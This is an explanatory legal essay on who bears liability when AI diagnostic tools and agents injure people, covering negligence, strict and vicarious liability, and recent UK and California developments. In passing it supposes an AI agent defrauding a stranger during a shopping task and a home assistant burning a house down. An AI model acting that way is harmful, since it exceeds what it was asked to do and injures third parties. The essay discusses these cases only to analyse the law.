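Both groups are safer. Total misses fall from 250 to 185, with 60 fewer injuries among men and five fewer among women. But both groups also lose their claims, so nearly as many women are harmed as before and none of them can now recover damages.

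A woman in this position cannot sue over the inequality itself. The doctor owed her reasonable care, and that duty does not require a new tool to benefit men and women equally. Her sex may be part of the reason she was injured, but a negligence claim depends only on how the doctor treated her. If the tool were worse for women than an unaided doctor, she could argue that the doctor should have known not to use it on her. That argument would depend on the tool's danger to her, regardless of how well it worked for men.

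Selbst is unsure what the law should do about this, since banning the tool would lead to more deaths, mostly among men. But his example depends heavily on the doctor not knowing about the difference. If the manufacturer had published separate results for women, a patient could bring an ordinary negligence claim against a doctor who accepted a negative result without ordering a worthwhile second test.

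Selbst had met a similar problem in earlier work with Solon Barocas on employment discrimination. American law forbids employers to discriminate intentionally and restricts neutral-looking hiring methods that disadvantage a protected group. An employer can defend such a method by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. One accepted way is to show that the method's results correlate with job performance. Machine-learning models are built to find such correlations, so Selbst and Barocas concluded that the models would often pass this test, even when the correlations reflect past discrimination.

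Selbst argues that both areas of law are limited because they depend on finding someone whose choice was wrong, whereas a statistical disparity may come from centuries of choices by many people. Without the business defence, employers would be liable for inequality they did not create, just as a doctor would be if held responsible for every gap in medical research. He is therefore more pessimistic about this problem than about the other complications. Courts may learn from experience what careful use of a tool looks like, but that will not make anyone at fault for unequal results.

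### Why courts may be slow to adapt

Courts usually adapt to new technology. After enough accidents, people learn what careful use involves, industries adopt customs, and judges and juries draw on both. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, expects this to continue because tort doctrines are inherently flexible and have worked for earlier inventions. Selbst accepts this history but gives three reasons why courts may not adapt to AI in the same way.

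The first is secrecy. Companies know a good deal about how their systems fail but often protect this knowledge as a trade secret. A machine-learning model is also much harder for outsiders to take apart and understand than an ordinary machine. An expert witness from one company may know nothing about another company's system. Judges in some criminal cases have refused to let defendants examine the software used against them.

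Selbst also doubts that errors will form patterns across places. A tool trained on one hospital's records may fail differently from the same tool elsewhere, and some hospitals build their own tools. This objection is somewhat weaker now than in 2020, because many organisations use the same few general-purpose models, and a weakness that one organisation finds may affect all the others.

The third obstacle, speed, has become more serious. A tool's makers may replace it before courts have worked out what careful use of it requires. Research has the same difficulty. For example, the radiology experiment that Spitzer and colleagues published in 2026 tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

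Most of Selbst's remedies aim to give users and courts more information. He wants legislation to require developers to make AI systems at least interpretable and transparent, although interpretability exposes only some errors. Documentation would state what a tool is for, what data it was trained on and how well it performs. He also suggests a public collection of AI failures, and governments could encourage companies to contribute by offering tax incentives or legal protection. Companies could pay outsiders to find harmful errors, as they already do for security flaws.

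He also considers legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal to match the standard of care to the risk of the AI's recommendation. A doctor could follow a suggestion to run an extra test even if nobody had specially validated the tool. She could prescribe a powerful drug on its advice only if someone had validated the tool by an appropriate process. Some recommendations, such as giving thalidomide to a pregnant woman, would never be acceptable. Courts would then need to worry about undetectable errors only where the stakes are high. The scheme works less well for the mole classifier, whose most dangerous output is "benign". That answer recommends doing nothing, which seems low-risk but can be fatal, so the standard would have to count the risk of leaving a disease untreated.

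Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes a standard that would not require anyone to understand individual errors. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injuries more often than the combined average for all the people and AI systems doing the same activity. The standard would become stricter as AI improved. But it applies to the algorithm, so it would not guide a doctor in using one. And because it relies on an overall average, the diagnostic tool in the table would pass even though it barely helps women.

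### What clinicians learned at Duke

The best evidence against Selbst's pessimism comes from a study he cites. After its earlier sepsis alerts failed, Duke introduced a deep-learning tool called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department. The tool calculated each patient's risk every hour. When the risk was high, a specially trained nurse phoned the doctor, who decided whether to treat. Only about one in five of these warnings was correct, and the developers did not try to explain how the tool assessed risk.

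Clinicians may have trusted the tool too much at first, but they adjusted with experience. The nurses began reading a patient's records before calling the doctor, a step the designers had not planned. Selbst takes this as a sign that users can develop new expertise, which could lead to new ideas of negligence. If checking the records became normal practice, a nurse who didn't check them might be careless even though she could not see how the tool worked.

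Duke also gave staff a one-page sheet describing the tool's purpose and limits, with warnings not to use the tool for diagnosis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. A patient harmed by such use could cite the sheet in court. A careless lawyer's client could use the bar guidance on AI in the same way.

The Duke study has limits as evidence about other hospitals. Its researchers relied on interviews and observation and did not measure how many of the tool's errors the nurses caught. False alarms were also easier to learn from than missed cases, because a doctor could assess the patient soon after each warning, whereas a missed case prompted no telephone call. Elish and Watkins's *Repairing Innovation* describes how much human labour it took to fit the tool into the hospital's existing routines, and Duke had a dedicated team, monthly review meetings and nurses assigned to the task.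 A hospital that just buys a tool and switches it on may learn much less, and courts will have little to learn from unless hospitals share what they find.

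## What the argument means for deployers under fault, vicarious and strict liability

A patient who cannot show that her doctor was careless must seek compensation from someone else, and Selbst doubts that she will get it from the tool's manufacturer. One wrong reading does not prove that the tool is defective. Even if she can show that it errs too often, a sound tool might have made the same mistake, and Selbst finds no principled way to tell whether the defect caused her injury.

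Suppose a sound tool would misdiagnose 50 of 1,000 patients, and a defective one would misdiagnose those 50 and 30 others. If nobody can tell the two groups apart, each of the 80 can show only a 37.5% chance that the defect injured her. Courts require more than 50%, so all 80 lose. If the defective tool misdiagnosed 120 patients, the chance would rise to 58% and all 120 could win, including the 50 whom a sound tool would also have misdiagnosed.

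Selbst therefore concludes that where society decides AI is too useful to give up, it will probably need to compensate victims without finding anyone at fault. He names strict liability, broad insurance and regulation in advance as alternatives to fault. He models regulation on drug approval, because people use drugs without understanding how they work, and cites Andrew Tutt's proposal for an "FDA for Algorithms", named after the US agency that approves medicines. He also mentions algorithmic impact assessments, which borrow from environmental law and would make organisations disclose more about their systems.

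Strict liability and insurance can compensate an injured patient. Regulation may prevent injuries, but it does not compensate a patient harmed by an approved tool. It could still help indirectly, because Selbst expects a regulator to learn where AI systems commonly fail, and impact assessments to give the public similar information, which would help negligence law adapt. He sees no need to choose only one of these approaches.

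### The hospital's own negligence

The hospital's vicarious liability does not help a patient whose doctor was careful, because it depends on a tort by the doctor. The patient would have to show that the hospital itself was careless in choosing, testing or monitoring the tool.

A hospital can notice patterns of error that one doctor cannot. Suppose a vendor advertises a 5% error rate, but the tool errs 10% of the time on this hospital's patients. A doctor who uses it 20 times should expect two errors instead of one, a difference she could easily put down to chance. A hospital that uses it 2,000 times should expect about 200 errors instead of 100. The hospital still would not know which new readings were wrong, but it would have good reason to withdraw the tool or require a second reading.

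The hospital would have to look for these errors. A missed cancer may be discovered only months later, perhaps at another hospital, so careful monitoring would include following up some of the patients the tool cleared. Selbst adds that a user could be liable for continuing to use a tool without installing a fix for a known problem.

To prove causation, the patient must still show that proper monitoring would have revealed the problem before her screening and that she would then have received the right diagnosis. Her claim also fails if the tool works as well as the vendor promised, because a hospital that replaces a 10% error rate with a 5% one, and keeps checking the results, has probably taken reasonable care. Selbst allows that undetectable errors might be a reason to avoid a tool even if it is safer overall, but few courts are likely to find a hospital negligent for using a tool that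 halves its misdiagnoses.

English law may require more of hospitals. In July 2026 lawyers and academics completed the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how existing law applies to AI. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

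Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. A National Health Service trust, which runs public hospitals, has a "non-delegable" duty to its patients, so it remains responsible even when it delegates the work. The trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the developer supplied a defective tool, although it could seek a contribution from the developer afterwards.

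A non-delegable duty spares the patient from working out which organisation was responsible for a defect. It probably does not help her if the tool had no defect and made one of its expected errors. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026), in *New tech, old law part 2*, explain that such a duty makes a party liable for the negligence of whoever performs a function it has outsourced, so someone must still have been negligent.

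Clyde & Co also describes a case very close to Selbst's, in which a clinician reasonably relies on a tool, the output is wrong and the patient is harmed. The defendant will argue there was no breach, and the patient may have to pursue the developer instead. But English product liability law may not cover software that is not part of a physical product, and reform could take some time. Meanwhile, a radiologist might be negligent for refusing to use an effective tool. The law could therefore push doctors towards AI while leaving some of the patients it harms without a claim.

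### What strict liability would pay and cost

The table compares what an injured patient could recover from the hospital under each rule, assuming that the tool's error caused her injury and that any carelessness contributed to it.

| Rule | Doctor careless, hospital careful | Doctor careful, hospital careless | Both careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability for the doctor | Hospital pays | No recovery | No recovery |
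| Hospital's own negligence | No recovery | Hospital pays | No recovery |
| Strict liability for AI errors | Hospital pays | Hospital pays | Hospital pays |

Only strict liability covers the last column, which contains the patients Selbst is most concerned about. But it could discourage hospitals from adopting safer tools. In his hospital example, a tool reduces misdiagnoses from 100 to 50 per 1,000 screenings. If each misdiagnosis costs $200,000 in damages, a strictly liable hospital pays $10 million with the tool. Without it, the hospital pays only patients who can prove carelessness, which comes to $6 million if 30 of the 100 can do so. Adopting the tool would halve misdiagnoses but cost the hospital $4 million more in damages.

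The result depends on how many patients could have won their cases before. If 60 could have, the hospital would pay $12 million without the tool and save $2 million by adopting it. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people, such as the patients here who avoid a misdiagnosis.

A legislature could remove this disincentive by making hospitals strictly liable for all misdiagnoses, whether a person or a machine made them. The hospital would then pay $20 million without the tool and $10 million with it. This would change medical law much more than a rule about AI would. An insurance fund could also compensate every misdiagnosed patient, but hospitals would have less reason to choose accurate tools unless their premiums reflected their error rates.

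### Treating the AI as the employee

Some scholars would make the deployer vicariously liable for the AI itself. Ramakrishnan cites Lior (2020) as an example. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, argues that people or companies should pay when a machine they deploy does something that would be a tort if a person had done it. Hiring staff creates a risk that they will injure someone while doing the employer's work, even though the hiring is not careless. Huberman thinks deploying a machine creates a similar risk.

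Huberman calls the machine a "pure legal agent", whose actions have legal consequences only for its deployer. The machine would not become a legal person, so nobody could sue it, and the deployer could not recover losses from it.

Huberman would hold deployers liable only when the machine's outward behaviour falls below the standard of a reasonable person, because making them pay for every injury would be absolute liability. If a self-driving car missed a stop sign and hit a pedestrian, its deployer would be liable only if a reasonable driver would have seen the sign and avoided the collision. A court could decide this without examining the car's algorithms.

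Huberman draws on three examples from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. In the first, a crane operator misjudges where to put a steel frame and drops it on a passer-by. In the second, the operator does everything right but a defective crane tips over. In the third, a computer operates the crane and drops the frame in the wrong place. Current law treats the computer's mistake like the defective crane. Abbott thinks it is closer to the human operator's mistake, because the computer has taken over the operator's job. He would hold the manufacturer liable, whereas Huberman focuses on the deployer.

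Huberman writes about machines that act physically, whereas a mole classifier only gives advice. If a court extended the theory to such tools, it could help many of the patients in Selbst's hospital example, whom doctors alone would have diagnosed correctly. If a reasonable doctor would have recognised the melanoma, the tool's answer would count as "negligent" and the hospital would pay, even though the doctor was reasonable to rely on the tool. But the theory offers little help with a personalised drug recommendation that no doctor could have made, because there is no ordinary human performance to compare it with.

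This extension also brings back the cost problem, because a hospital might pay for most of the tool's errors even though the tool had made its patients safer. In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) supports the general idea of holding third parties responsible for what algorithms do, but finds that most available versions of vicarious liability fail his criteria, which include good outcomes and a realistic chance of adoption.

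### Comparing an AI system with everyone doing the same work

Under the standard that Diamantis proposed in 2025, an algorithm is negligent if its injury rate exceeds a benchmark for all the people and AI systems doing the same work:

benchmark = (human share × human injury rate) + (AI share × average AI injury rate)

The table applies this formula to a diagnostic tool with a 5% error rate, treating every error as an injury.

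| Situation | Human share and error rate | AI share and average error rate | Benchmark | Result for the 5% tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do most of the work | 60% at 10% | 40% at 5% | 6% + 2% = 8% | Passes |
| Better AI does most of the work | 10% at 10% | 90% at 3% | 1% + 2.7% = 3.7% | Fails |
| This tool does most of the work | 10% at 10% | 90% at 5% | 1% + 4.5% = 5.5% | Passes |

As the first two rows show, a hospital that keeps an old tool after others have adopted better ones may become liable even though its own tool has not changed. This gives hospitals a reason to upgrade.

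But when the tool passes, it still misdiagnoses 50 of every 1,000 patients. The doctor was reasonable to rely on it, and by this standard the tool was not negligent either, so those patients recover nothing on either ground. This inference follows directly from judging a system by its average. Diamantis wants companies to release all the algorithms that make people safer overall, while Selbst is concerned about the people those algorithms still injure.

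The third row shows a difficulty when one tool dominates a field. If it is the only AI in use and errs less often than people, its error rate can never exceed the benchmark, because its own errors make up most of the average. Ramakrishnan makes a similar objection to comparing a model with human professionals. If nearly all competent doctors use the same model, their error rate becomes the model's error rate, so the comparison can hardly show the model doing worse than they do.

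### Ramakrishnan's case against vicarious liability

Ramakrishnan has several other objections to treating AI as an employee. In one of his examples, a person tells an AI agent to buy supplies for a party and, while doing so, the agent defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Employers are not normally liable for wrongs outside the employee's job, so courts would have to stretch vicarious liability to hold the user or developer liable.

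Ramakrishnan is also concerned that looking for fault in the AI distracts from the fault of the people responsible for it. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that a mushroom is edible. A court might call the model negligent if it made up the answer. But if it took the answer from a bad database that its developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably given the information it had. Ramakrishnan thinks it absurd for this to excuse the developer. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that connects a careful tool to an outdated list of drug interactions. The patient should be able to sue over the hospital's choice of list without first proving that the tool was careless to rely on it.

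General-purpose models are even harder to compare with people. Doctors are an obvious comparison for a diagnostic tool, but Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs an entire smart home and burns it down. It is unclear which people or other AI systems a court should use to calculate a normal rate of such fires.

He concedes that vicarious liability has one important advantage. Negligence law usually imposes no duty to avoid causing strangers purely financial loss. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a lender lost money by relying on a carelessly prepared audit, and the court refused to make the accountants pay. A developer who carelessly releases a model that commits fraud could escape liability in the same way. Vicarious liability could cover such losses by treating the fraud as the model's own intentional tort.

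Ramakrishnan would rather extend negligence to cover such cases. He also proposes a malfunction rule, under which a jury could hear a case without further evidence of carelessness if a model does something closely resembling an intentional tort or crime, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. This could help someone defrauded by an AI agent. It would probably not help a patient injured by a tool with a known 5% error rate, since everyone expected occasional mistakes.

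Ramakrishnan defends negligence but warns that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He concludes that regulation that applies before harm occurs is urgently needed. Hospitals may likewise have an incentive not to record an AI tool's errors, because the records could become evidence against them. Selbst and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much negligence can achieve, but both want regulators to produce information that lawsuits alone may not.

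### When no one reviews each step

Selbst assumes that a person decides whether to follow the AI's recommendation about a patient, but AI agents can act without that person. Suppose a hospital's agent reads test results and cancels follow-up appointments for patients it classifies as low-risk. No doctor has relied on a recommendation, so there is no user whose care a court can assess. A patient's claim would concern the hospital's decision to let the agent cancel appointments by itself.

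This may make the hospital's negligence easier to prove. A court doesn't need to know why the agent made the mistake to decide whether the hospital should have required a doctor's approval before any cancellation. But the patient must still show that the doctor would have kept the appointment. If no doctor could have checked the agent's prediction, the doctor might have approved the cancellation anyway.

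Agents also weaken Selbst's claim that the kind of harm remains foreseeable. In 2020 he allowed for this exception in the case of artificial general intelligence, which he thought was many years away at best. He also saw that such AI could have the opposite effect, because courts may treat more kinds of harm as foreseeable if everyone knows that a system might do almost anything. A hospital that gives an agent access to patients' records and its own bank account could hardly claim that a privacy breach or a mistaken payment was unforeseeable.

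A 2026 dispute over online shopping raised a related question, whether an AI agent's actions count as the customer's or the developer's. Amazon objected to Perplexity's AI-powered browser, which used Amazon's website on customers' behalf. The legal blog internetcases reports that in August a federal appeals court treated the customer as the person using the site and Perplexity's technology as the tool, so Perplexity avoided liability. According to JOLT Digest, the judges relied on the fact that the agent ran on the customer's device. An earlier ruling had treated Perplexity more like a friend the customer had sent to the shop.

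The appeals court applied laws on access to computers, so its decision does not settle who pays when an agent injures someone. But if courts adopted the same view in injury cases, they would treat agents as tools, and the injured person would still have to show that whoever used the agent was careless.

### The English statement and the California statute

Bishop and Richards-Gaskin report the English taskforce's view that an organisation generally cannot be vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a legal person and so cannot itself be liable. The organisation can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. Huberman's "pure legal agent" would avoid the problem of legal personhood, but English courts would have to accept a new legal category. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes US law on responsibility for an AI agent's actions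 as unsettled.

California has instead barred defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The rule is in section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which legislators passed in 2025 as AB 316, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. Defendants can still use any other defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and can show that someone else was partly at fault.

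The statute covers more than agents. It defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), which would probably include the mole classifier. DLA Piper (2026) suggests that other states may also stop defendants from arguing that AI is a responsible third party, as defendants did in one German and one Canadian case.

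The law's sponsor expects it to "help ensure there is accountability" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). It should help when a company blames its own software, but it does not create strict liability or excuse the patient from proving breach. In Selbst's example, the hospital could defeat the patient's negligence claim without arguing that the AI acted autonomously, by showing that it chose and monitored the tool carefully and that its doctor reasonably relied on the result.
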